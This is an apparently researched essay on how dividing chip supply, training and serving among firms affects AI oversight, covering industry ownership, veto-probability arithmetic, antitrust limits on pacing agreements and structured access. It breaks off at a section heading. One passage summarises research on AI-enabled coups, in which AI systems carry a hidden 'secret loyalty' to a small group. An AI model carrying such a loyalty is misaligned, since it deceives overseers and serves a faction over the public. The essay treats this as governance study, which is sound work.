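# Whether splitting chip supply, model training and deployment among different firms affects AI safety oversight

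## How chips, data centres, training and serving are divided among firms

Building a large AI model takes several steps: a company designs the chips, a factory makes them, a data centre houses them, and a laboratory uses them to train the model. Computers in a data centre, often a different one, then run the finished model whenever a user sends it a request. A single corporation can own nearly all of this, but more often several firms share the work under contracts that few outsiders have read.

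People who study AI governance disagree about how this division affects safety oversight. Oversight here means that people other than those doing the work can see it, judge it, stop or change it, and hold someone answerable. Some want different firms to handle the stages so that they can check one another, while others would prefer one firm to control the whole chain. Still others think legal duties matter more than ownership, which changed a good deal across the industry during 2026.

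### From a chip design to an answer

Claude, the model family of the company Anthropic, makes a useful example because so many other firms have a hand in it.

The first firm is the chip maker, which designs and sells AI chips. Amazon fills this role for part of Claude's computing. *What is OpenAI and Broadcom's 'Jalapeño' AI chip* (The Indian Express, 2026) lists Amazon's Trainium among in-house designs. The chip maker sends design files to a factory and gets finished chips back. No model exists at this stage, so there are no weights to steal and no user data to read.

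A compute provider owns or operates data centres and makes their computing power available to others or to its own AI unit. In this example, Amazon is also the compute provider. In 2025 it built a data centre in Indiana specifically for Anthropic and equipped it with Amazon's own chips, according to *一场IPO，牵动整个AI产业链* from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026). Amazon keeps ownership of the machines that Anthropic uses.

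Anthropic is the training lab, the company that trains a general-purpose model. It loads data and code onto the rented machines, and the training run produces weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Anthropic owns these weights, but they sit on another company's hardware, and encryption, access rules and contract terms are needed to keep that company's staff from reading them. Anthropic also uses more computing for research and development than for serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and that Anthropic estimated less than a third of this went on serving customers.

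The serving provider is the company that runs a trained model to answer users' requests. Anthropic sells access to Claude directly, but Amazon and Google sell it too, and 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through those two, according to a Russian summary of its prospectus, *IPO Anthropic обнажило финансовую зависимость технологических гигантов друг от друга* (2026). To answer a request, a machine needs the model's weights in its memory and the text of the request, so the firm that operates the machine handles both, even if it has promised not to look at either.

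The last firm in the chain is often an application company, which builds a product on a model that another firm trained. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement between Anthropic and Salesforce, which sells software for keeping customer records. Businesses use Claude as an interface while their data stay in Salesforce's system. When an employee asks a question, Salesforce knows who is asking and holds the records. The serving provider receives the question and any extracts the model needs, then sends text back, so Salesforce does not need the model's weights.

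The division of work among firms commonly varies in two ways. First, an application company may fine-tune a model, training it further on its own data. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the base model, a second adapts it, and the records come from two hospitals, so at least four parties have shaped what the doctor reads. Second, the training lab may release an open-weight model, publishing the weights so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. The lab then sees none of the requests sent to those copies and cannot take the copies back.

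### Owning many stages, dominating one

Vertical integration means that one company owns several successive stages of production. Google is the fullest example. It makes chips, builds the data centres that house them, and owns both the models and the applications and devices that use them, from Android phones to Waymo cars. Tom Braithwaite (2026) notes in a Financial Times column, published in Arabic by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, that Google's parent company likes to call this the "full stack".

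Horizontal concentration means that few companies compete at one and the same stage. The standard example is AI chips, where Nvidia has the largest share of the market, according to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Either condition can exist without the other. Google has rivals at every stage it owns, while Nvidia grew to its present size mainly by selling chips to other people's data centres. (It has since begun to offer specialised AI models for businesses, as Semafor's *Amazon takes a jab at Nvidia over chips shift* (2026) reports.)

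*On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) profiled 25 leading companies, from AI labs to the makers of the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon. It also analysed 300 relationships between them, 80 mergers and acquisitions, and 40 antitrust cases. At that time, firms mostly grew within their own stage of the supply chain without buying rivals. Semiconductor firms that integrated vertically expanded into the stages that supplied them, while AI companies formed partnerships with cloud providers.

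A far larger map, published by Cen and colleagues in November 2026, covers 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties between them. They used a language model to extract ties from more than 13,000 public documents, then filtered the results. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's share. One divided by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. The 740 companies in chips and computing are as concentrated as about 18 equal-sized companies would be, and the 1,204 companies in models are as concentrated as about 28 would be. Computing and hardware had the highest index of the categories they compared.

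A "share" here is a share of reported ties, not of revenue. The paper suggests that revenue would probably be more concentrated. Its search started from 36 model developers and English-language pages, so firms close to the big labs feature prominently. The paper concludes that concentration is rising over time, but I would put this more weakly. Two of its three measures drift upwards, but the third is one divided by the index, and by the paper's own definition a rise in that number means less concentration.

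### Degrees of ownership

Much of the industry operates somewhere between full ownership and ordinary trade. OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centres but found that lenders charged it a steep premium, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. At a one-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas, it settled for a compromise in which SB Energy builds and operates the campus, while OpenAI controls the layout of the chip clusters, the racks, the cooling and the power systems. OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank each put $500 million into SB Energy. In February 2026 OpenAI still owned no data centres, but it had design authority over every campus it occupied.

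An AI company's "own chip" can involve several firms. In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for inference (running a trained model). OpenAI initiated the design around its own models and products. Broadcom supplied the chip implementation, networking and silicon manufacturing, and Celestica worked on boards and racks, according to Verdict's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to launch Jalapeño intelligence chip*. The companies planned a first deployment by the end of 2026. Anthropic is at an earlier stage, with a chip design team of 15 people, according to reporting by The Information cited in Parekh (2026), *AI*.

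Some of the hardware behind Claude belongs to a financing vehicle that does no AI work itself. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the financial blog capefearadvisors, says the vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Anthropic also has a twenty-year lease on a Kentucky campus owned by the data-centre company TeraWulf. CFi.CN reports that Google backs $19 billion of that commitment and would pay the remaining rent or the cost of ending the contract if Anthropic became insolvent.

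Long contracts can tie firms together almost as closely as ownership. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, though such contracts usually run for five years or less. The promise may not hold for the full term, since one cloud economist quoted by CFi.CN expects the two sides to renegotiate well before the end. Exclusive rights also tie firms together, but they can lapse. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and once had exclusive access to its technology. According to one of the documents that Cen and colleagues collected, the partnership was no longer exclusive by April 2026, though Microsoft kept its access through 2032.

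Under all of these arrangements, some firms own shares in others. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all backed Anthropic by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). CFi.CN expected Google to hold about 13% of the company after its stock-market listing in November, and named Broadcom and the chip manufacturer TSMC among the firms taking part in a separate $26 billion share sale. Some stakes carry no voting rights. Amazon's $8 billion of convertible notes were turning into non-voting shares, as capefearadvisors found in Amazon's quarterly report. A customer can also gain a stake in its supplier. The chip maker AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares in stages as OpenAI installs AMD's chips.

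Anthropic is trying to rent less computing capacity from Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Under a plan named Anthropic Direct, developers are building about a dozen large data centres to its specifications, which it will fill with processors it controls, according to newmoney's *Anthropic*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. The first sites still belong to other companies, such as Hut 8, which is developing one in Louisiana for 2027.

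### Who owns what in late 2026

The table gives the main position of nine companies at each stage. Much of it comes from press accounts of filings and announcements. Entries such as "own models" do not indicate how good the models are.

| Company | Chips | Data centres | Training | Serving and applications | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Own TPU chips, designed with Broadcom | Owns | Gemini | Own cloud, apps and devices; also sells Claude | Braithwaite; NDTV |
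| SpaceX, with xAI | Has used Nvidia's; building a chip factory | Owns; rents capacity to Anthropic | Grok | Grok inside the social network X | Braithwaite; Cen and colleagues |
| Amazon | Own Trainium, plus Nvidia's | Owns | Own models; a frontier model in development | Sells access to other firms' models, including Claude | Braithwaite; The Indian Express |
| Microsoft | Own Maia, plus Nvidia's | Owns; also rents from specialist providers | Own models; access to OpenAI's through 2032 | Own cloud; OpenAI's models in its products | Cen and colleagues; The Indian Express |
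| Meta | Own designs, plus Nvidia's | Owns; also a $10 billion contract with Google Cloud | Own models | Own apps | Parekh; Cen and colleagues |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, with Broadcom; buys from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras | Owned none in February 2026; controls design | GPT models | ChatGPT and Codex; other firms' clouds also serve its models | Tom's Hardware; Verdict |
| Anthropic | Small design team; uses Google's and Amazon's chips, among others | Rents; sites to its own specification under way | Claude | Sells directly and through Amazon and Google | CFi.CN; newmoney |
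| Nvidia | Own designs; largest market share | Mainly supplies other owners | Specialised models | Agreed to buy Hugging Face; deal not closed | NDTV; Semafor |
| Mistral (open-weight models) | Buys | Borrowed $830 million to fund one | Own models | Itself, and anyone who runs its published weights | Cen and colleagues |

Mistral, the smallest company in the table, also has a tie to the chip supply chain. In September 2025, ASML, which makes the lithography machines used to produce chips, took a stake of about 11% in Mistral and an advisory seat on its strategic committee.

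### Where the industry is moving, and why

The notable vertical movement in Aguirre's study was towards chips, but by 2026 companies were moving in both directions. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders in April that nearly all AI so far had run on Nvidia's chips "but a new shift has started", Semafor reports. Amazon says it does not mind whose model wins because it will supply computing to everyone, but Jassy has acknowledged that the company is developing a frontier model. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and Braithwaite counted the word "vertically" 59 times in the share-sale document SpaceX filed in May.

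Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, is moving into model distribution. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the platform on which developers share open-weight models, for about $12.93 billion. Roughly $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's investors and up to about $1 billion to employees who stay, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. More than 18 million people use the platform and have shared at least 3 million models on it, according to Nvidia figures repeated in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. The purchase would give Nvidia control of a main route by which published weights reach the people who run them.

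Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, pledged that the platform would stay open to other firms' chips and clouds. NDTV reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia gain control of a basic distribution point for AI. Such questions are not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to any action.

Companies mostly cite cost and supply as reasons to integrate. A firm that designs its own chips depends less on Nvidia and, at sufficient scale, can save money. Amazon claims savings of 30% to 40% on certain workloads with its Trainium chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in June that designing more of the stack would let the company "serve more intelligence with greater efficiency". Braithwaite points out that larger firms also get cheaper capital and better access to electricity. OpenAI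 lacked roughly these advantages when it sought data-centre loans.

Companies also have a technical reason to integrate. Jaspreet Bindra and Anuj Magazine, writing in Mint in July 2026, argue that technology industries integrate while the interfaces between layers are unsettled and split up once those interfaces become standard. A model's architecture affects which hardware suits it, and the economics of hardware determine which models are worth building, so a company that controls both can adjust them together. If their argument is right, the present wave of integration could reverse. They and Braithwaite both cite IBM, which dominated mainframes as an integrated company and then lost control of the personal computer after building it from other firms' parts. IBM's history lends some support to the idea of a reversal in AI but doesn't indicate when one might happen.

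More firms now work at the user's end of the chain. According to Hopkins and colleagues, a single organisation did all the work in early machine learning, but organisations later outsourced data, then training, and after 2022 the base model itself. The number of organisations mapped by Cen and colleagues has also kept growing. A few large companies are therefore expanding into more stages of the chain, while a growing number of smaller ones build on what they sell.

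### The four parts of oversight

Overseeing such a chain involves observing what happens, judging whether it is dangerous, intervening, and being accountable for the outcome. A firm can do one of these without being able to do the others. Amazon, for example, could presumably halt the machines in Indiana without being able to tell whether the model on them is dangerous. An outside evaluator might recognise a dangerous model but have no way to stop it.

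Seeing means finding out that a training run is under way, what a model can do, or what people are using it for. In Hopkins and colleagues' model, the owner of a component can see only a certain number of steps up the supply chain. It knows its suppliers, and perhaps its suppliers' suppliers, but cannot see interactions further up.

Judging requires information and the competence and independence to interpret it. A bill for computing time shows that the machines were in use, but does not by itself show whether they were training a new model or answering customers. Investors learned how Anthropic's computing divides between the two because the company estimated the split in a filing.

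Intervening means stopping or changing the work, such as by cutting off computing power, closing a customer's account, or withdrawing or retraining a model. Hopkins and colleagues describe control as dispersed when a supplier can make a change that the downstream firm cannot undo with any adjustment of its own. For example, if the lab behind the medical app updates its base model and the summaries get worse, the app's developer may be able to fix the problem only by switching suppliers.

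Answering for a failure means that an identifiable person or firm has to explain it to a court, a regulator or a customer and bear the consequences. The European Union's AI law assigns duties by role, such as model provider. Fine-tuning makes it harder to establish what happened, because the effects of the base model and the later data blend in the finished system. If a medical app invents a diagnosis, the fault could lie with the lab that trained the base model, the app's developer or a hospital's records, and the app's output alone will rarely show which.

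## The case for keeping the stages in separate firms

The simplest argument for separate firms is that each company in the chain can withhold something the next one needs. If a single company owns every stage, nobody outside it can intervene in this way. *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, makes this argument. The essay is about how to slow AI down, and it assumes that the technology might cause a catastrophe.

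### One cautious firm out of five

Companies competing to build powerful AI may each take less care for fear that another will get there first. AI Impacts is unsure whether the incentives make AI development a race, but companies that believe they are in one may speed up anyway. Fewer companies would believe this if there were fewer competitors, so AI Impacts wants competitors at the same stage to merge or cooperate, which it calls horizontal integration. Taken to its limit, this becomes horizontal concentration, with one firm left at each stage.

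Competitors within each stage could merge while the stages stayed in separate firms. AI Impacts imagines an industry with exactly one company at each of five stages: making the chips, maintaining operating systems, collecting training data, training base models and fine-tuning them. Any of these companies could decide that the new systems were getting frightening and slow development down. Its customers would have no competitor to turn to, so only one of the five companies would need to be cautious. If one company owned all five stages, there would be no race either, but the decision to slow down would depend on that company's judgement alone.

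AI Impacts concedes that none of the five firms could stop development completely, because there are several ways to make progress. A lab that cannot buy new chips can still look for better training methods on the chips it has, and installed operating systems keep working if their maker stops updating them. Each firm could therefore only make further development harder, some more than others.

The conclusion is that "horizontal integration is good and vertical integration is bad." Competition law typically leans the other way. AI Impacts accepts the usual view for technologies whose progress is plainly good, since competition speeds progress and lowers prices. It rejects that view only where faster progress could itself be dangerous.

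A reader who commented on the forum copy of *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* moderately agreed but thought that the number of owners mattered less than how central the main hubs are to the whole process, from sand and energy to finished models, because whoever controls the hubs controls the rest. The reader added that profits tend to collect at the same hubs, so the companies that control them will also have the most money for resisting regulation. This is a problem for the argument, because the firm best placed to slow AI down may also profit most from faster development.

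### How much splitting the chain changes the odds

AI Impacts gives no numbers, but a hypothetical example helps show what its argument depends on. If each firm independently has a 20% chance of holding back from a dangerous project, an integrated monopolist holds back 20% of the time. If five different firms each monopolize one stage, the chance that all five carry on is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one holds back is about 67%.

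Competition within a stage changes this a lot. A lab turned away by one chip maker can go to another, so a stage closes only if every rival there holds back. If each of *k* stages has *n* rivals, and each firm holds back with probability *p*, the chance that at least one stage closes is

1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᵏ

If each stage has three rivals, all three hold back 0.2³ of the time, or 0.8%, and the chance of this happening in at least one of five stages is about 3.9%. Three integrated rivals, each owning a whole chain, would all hold back only 0.8% of the time. Splitting the chain therefore makes a stoppage almost five times as likely, though still unlikely. The 67% figure assumed a monopoly at each stage as well as separation between stages.

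Even one monopoly has a large effect, though. If one company sold all the chips while the other four stages had three rivals each, the chance would be about 23%, nearly all of it due to the chip maker. The industry looked somewhat like this when Nvidia's chips ran almost all AI. Every company that starts selling a usable chip of its own weakens that bottleneck.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Firms read the same test results and hear from the same officials, so they may well become alarmed or stay calm together. The middle column below shows the results if all firms follow one shared judgement half the time and decide independently the other half. The shared judgement is to hold back in 20% of cases.

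| Industry | Independent judgements | Shared half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated monopolist | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Five stages, one firm at each | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| Three integrated rivals | 0.8% | 10% | 20% |
| Five stages, three rivals at each | 3.9% | 12% | 20% |

If firms tend to make the same judgements, oversight is weaker where one refusal is enough to stop a project and stronger where every rival has to refuse. In both cases, splitting the chain has less of an advantage, and if the firms always agree, ownership makes no difference.

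The calculation also assumes that suppliers are as likely to hold back as the lab, but a supplier may know little about what its customer is building and would lose money by refusing. Suppose the training lab still has a 20% chance of holding back, while each of the other four monopolists has only a 2% chance. The chance that at least one firm holds back is then about 26%, so the four extra vetoes add six percentage points.

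Finally, the formula doesn't distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. A firm might misread the evidence, or claim danger to put pressure on a customer that has become a competitor. If each firm has a 5% chance of refusing a harmless project, one integrated company blocks 5% of harmless projects, while five firms that each control one stage block about 23%. Splitting the stages increases justified refusals a little more than threefold and unjustified ones more than fourfold. Someone who thinks delay does little harm and catastrophe is likely would probably accept that trade-off, but someone who expects large benefits from AI, or fears that a less careful developer will use the delay to catch up, has good reason not to.

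### Who commands the means of building AI

The second argument for separation is about power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI far more capable than today's to seize control of a state. Coups have always needed many people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse to take part. AI systems that replaced those people could answer to one leader. Whoever built the systems could also give them what the paper calls a secret loyalty. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

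One of their many remedies is "vertical disintegration", which would spread decisions about AI among more companies. They would encourage firms that specialise in fine-tuning models, building tools around them or selling access to them, and discourage AI companies from designing chips in-house. The industry has since moved towards in-house chip design, with chips such as OpenAI's Jalapeño.

Davidson and colleagues mention keeping the stages in separate firms only in a phrase and a footnote, so their reasoning has to be partly inferred. Elsewhere they worry that a leading lab could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by buying more chips, including chips that its own AI systems had designed. If the lab depends on another company for those chips, that company might notice the build-up and could refuse to supply the lab. If other firms sell access to a model, the lab's executives are less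 likely to be the only people who can use it.

Davidson and colleagues disagree with AI Impacts about horizontal concentration. They argue that a single leading project raises the risk of a coup, because no outsider would have the expertise to audit its systems and because government and the armed forces would depend on one supplier. In the industry AI Impacts describes, exactly one company trains base models. Davidson and colleagues would consider that company dangerous even if four other companies handled other stages of the chain. They accept that centralising development could reduce racing, leave more room for spending on safety and make weights harder to steal, and they call the balance complex. If a government centralises anyway, they suggest licensing several private organisations to fine-tune the project's systems and sell access to them, which would keep one trainer but divide the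 later stages.

The best objection to separating the stages on these grounds comes from their own analysis. A secret loyalty enters a model during its development, and they think it could survive later fine-tuning by someone else. They also warn that several suppliers of military AI would still share a single point of failure if they all built on one project's systems. Moving chip design out of the lab solves neither problem. Their proposal to split development among different teams is more direct, and a lab can adopt it no matter who owns the chips. Their case therefore supports having several capable labs more strongly than it supports separating chips from training. Separate chip supply is mainly useful against a lab trying to pull far ahead of the others.

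### Separation by law

Both arguments so far assume that the stages stay in separate firms, but without intervention they are not staying separate. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose that regulators keep them apart. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and find the lower layers highly concentrated. A company that owns a lower layer can favour its own products higher up and disadvantage rivals who depend on it.

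They propose structural separation, a rule that limits which lines of business a company may enter. They cite the Hepburn Act of 1906, which, with one exception, stopped American railroads from carrying the goods of any company in which they held a stake, so that a railroad had no freight of its own to favour. For AI, they would separate cloud computing from the layers above it and treat it as a utility, like electricity. If regulators decided that chips and cloud computing work better under one owner, they could separate both from the layers above instead.

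Google, Amazon and Microsoft would then have to choose between renting out computers and building models. A rule as broad as the railroad one might also cover Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic. Narechania and Sitaraman value separation partly because it is easy to enforce, since regulators only have to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. Under a rule that only requires fair treatment, regulators have to examine prices and practices, or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid of the platform they depend on.

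The effect on safety is less clear, since Narechania and Sitaraman focus mostly on prices, national security, inequality and democracy. They suggest that the layers every user relies on are good places to prevent misuse. A law could make cloud or model providers liable for what happens downstream, which might push them to screen their customers, but it wouldn't require breaking up any firms. Aguirre raises the possibility, without settling it, that unbundling AI companies, as governments have done with electricity and railways, might make third-party reporting work better. This is plausible because a sale between two firms leaves a contract and a second party whom a regulator can question, while a transfer inside one company may leave no public trace. But Aguirre also notes that an integrated company might find it easier to meet strict privacy and cybersecurity standards.

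This proposal conflicts with the one from AI Impacts. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that a separated cloud company could still choose its customers, so they would pair separation with a duty to serve everyone at uniform, published prices. While chips are scarce, they would consider a similar duty for chip designers and manufacturers. Such duties would remove the freedom to refuse customers, which is the purpose of separation for AI Impacts. Lawmakers could allow refusals on safety grounds, but a regulator would then have to tell a safety refusal from a commercial one, which requires the close monitoring that separation was supposed to avoid. Narechania and Sitaraman also think separation would encourage innovation, whereas AI Impacts favours it because it makes slowing down easier.

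The main practical objection is that American courts have been reluctant to break up companies. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to make Google sell its advertising exchange, although the court had earlier found that it held illegal monopolies in advertising technology. She instead imposed rules on its conduct and six years of supervision, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The ruling doesn't refute Narechania and Sitaraman, who want rules that apply before any violation, but it suggests that separation would have to come from new regulation rather than lawsuits under existing law.

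### Competition law and agreements to slow down

Where a stage has several rivals, the AI Impacts argument works only if all of them hold back. They could agree to do so, but the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids rivals from agreeing to reduce their industry's output, so the horizontal half of the argument may involve illegal conduct. The vertical half is fairly compatible with the law, because a supplier that turns away a customer on its own initiative has made no agreement with a rival.

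On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he urged the leading labs to slow down so that safety research could catch up. He asked for "a narrow waiver", which Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that opponents could describe such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing protections for joint research would cover it only in part.

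The request for an antitrust exemption met with suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in the Washington Monthly's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed a structure for safety talks instead. Europe's top competition official thinks competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, whereas AI Impacts fears it feeds a race.

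Other officials said that labs could already cooperate legally. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division at the time, offered a meeting to any lab with a concern and alluded to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which reports both officials' remarks, notes that this statement offers reassurance to companies that share technical information about threats, but doesn't necessarily settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, likewise saw no need for a waiver for the labs "to talk about safety", but the AI Impacts argument requires them to do more than talk.

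Specialists disagree about that harder case. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the labs hurt themselves by speaking of a slowdown. Competition economists look first at whether an agreement cuts output, so he thinks the labs could have stressed common safety protocols and let slower releases follow. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law protects restraints that serve a legitimate joint purpose.

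AI labs that agree on a common safety standard could end up treating it as a maximum. Something similar happened in Europe, where several carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

American companies also lack official guidance on collaborating with competitors. Guidelines from 2000 presumed that many collaborations were lawful if the participants together held no more than 20% of the market, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*. The old presumption would probably not have covered an agreement among all the leading labs. CEI, a free-market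 think tank, wants the new guidelines to include a safe harbour for AI safety, while AAI, which campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement, wants no safe harbours.

There is little evidence that antitrust law has prevented safety work. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, notes that a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic covered only publicly released models, and relays the suggestion that antitrust worries may limit work on unreleased ones. That may be true, but a lab also has commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model away from its rival.

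The legal risk is real at least in that four subscribers to AI services have filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The plaintiffs accept that AI needs to slow down for safety but object to companies arranging this by private agreement. Until a court or an agency settles what rivals may agree, a cautious lab is legally safer slowing down alone, but its customers can then switch to a competitor.

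## The case for one firm running every stage

Dividing the chain lets more firms refuse to take part, but also makes it harder to say who should have prevented a given harm. People who worry about this problem may prefer one company to train the model, run it and build the product. The researchers whose work supports this view mostly do not recommend it, so the case for a single firm has to be pieced together from accounts of the problems that division causes. For example, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe in detail what goes wrong when firms share the work, but they are also uneasy about how much already depends on Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

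### Many hands

When many people have contributed to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Ethicists call this the many-hands problem. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computers in 1996, pointing out that software is usually the work of groups, which often build on components from other groups. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) returns to her argument and concludes that societies are just as exposed as they were then and that more is at stake.

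Cobbe and colleagues think supply chains have made the problem worse. Software companies used to build other people's components into the finished products they shipped. Now the supplier of an AI component often runs it on the supplier's own computers, and customers send data to it over the internet. If a facial-recognition service performs badly on some groups of people, every application that relies on it has the same fault. Their developers may not know where the fault lies or be able to correct it.

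A firm can see only one step along the chain, or perhaps two, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call its "accountability horizon". The chain can also change from one request to the next. For example, software that detects a face in a video may send the image to a second company's service to identify the person, and then to a third company's system to record the sighting. If the video contains no face, neither other company is involved.

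Risk assessment is difficult when one firm trains a model and others build products with it, because it requires knowing both how the lab made the model and what people will use it for. The lab knows little about how people will use the model, and its customers know little about how the lab made it. A company that trained the model and also built the product would know both.

Suppliers also benefit from the present arrangement. According to Cobbe and colleagues, suppliers' service agreements reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will, while disclaiming responsibility for the consequences of its use. Customers, often small companies without AI expertise, typically have to accept these terms or go without the service. A company that owned the whole chain could not shift blame to a supplier or losses to a business customer.

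Cobbe and colleagues argue mostly from the structure of the industry. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) adds evidence of how people in these chains think, from interviews with 27 AI practitioners at companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but thought dealing with it was someone else's job, almost always outside their own team. One engineer had assembled a machine-translation demo from existing parts. He knew that translations could be biased, but expected the next engineer to know this too, and said the final responsibility lay with the client who put the service into use. Another interviewee compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment who can't stop a customer from turning the pipe into gun barrels.

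Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, which means dividing software into self-contained parts so that someone working on one part can ignore the rest. They say these engineers are in a different position from engineers at the largest vertically integrated companies, but they don't compare the two groups, so the interviews cannot show that integrated companies do better. Some interviews suggest that they might not. Engineers left ethics paperwork to contractors in their own company, and a researcher who regularly talked to customers said that filling in an ethics assessment was not his role. *No One to Blame* (2026) also treats responsibility being diluted among teams within an organisation as a separate problem.

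Merging four firms could therefore turn a problem between companies into one between departments. That would still be some improvement, since departments answer to the same chief executive, who can order one of them to fix the fault. An injured customer would also know which company to complain to.

### Keeping control of the model

A lab that publishes its weights gives up most of its power to correct mistakes. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues for keeping the weights and letting others use the model remotely. The developer can then control how people interact with the system, to prevent harmful uses and to stop users from bypassing the restrictions by altering or copying the model.

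This requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. For example, a developer who doesn't want a model to diagnose patients could turn away users who want it for that, instead of removing medical text from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls protect those limits. Without them, a user could retrain the model to do what its developer had tried to prevent.

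Shevlane's argument depends on the fact that a model is both information and a tool. Publishing only part of the information rarely separates good uses from bad ones, because users end up with either too little to run the model or enough to use it for anything. Researchers at Microsoft ran into this difficulty when they published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could either produce no text or find substitute code online and use the model without restriction.

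Recipients of a model's weights can also pass them on. If the lab instead runs the model on a server, it can screen requests, block users who break the rules and remove an ability that later proves harmful. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers should consider how a system reaches the public when deciding who must deal with its harms.

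OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2020, when it began selling access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. OpenAI said it could respond to misuse more easily this way, since it was hard to predict what people would build. It promised to cut off customers who used the models for harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. OpenAI also chose an API because sales would help pay for its research and because most smaller companies couldn't afford to run the models themselves. It might well have chosen one for those two reasons alone, so its choice is weak evidence that the safety benefits are large.

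OpenAI's later experience is better evidence. *Language model safety and misuse*, published after OpenAI had sold access to its models for about two years, reported that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most. If OpenAI had published the weights instead, it would have had to guess at misuse in advance, with much less chance to learn from its mistakes.

But a lab with these powers may not use them. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues found that AI services typically made few or no checks on customers' identities or intentions. They also think monitoring reveals only one or two steps of the chain. A lab that sells access to an application company sees the application's requests but may not know who is behind them. Someone who favours integration would see this as a reason for the lab to own the application too.

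None of this requires the lab to make its own chips. Shevlane also denies that structured access has to concentrate power in technology companies, because other bodies could make decisions about access, or governments could regulate the companies. His argument is therefore compatible with the part of the AI Impacts proposal that keeps chip supply separate, but it conflicts with Davidson and colleagues' wish to involve more outside firms in the later stages. If those firms held copies of the weights, thieves would have more places to steal them from, and more firms could change how the model behaves.

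### What each firm knows

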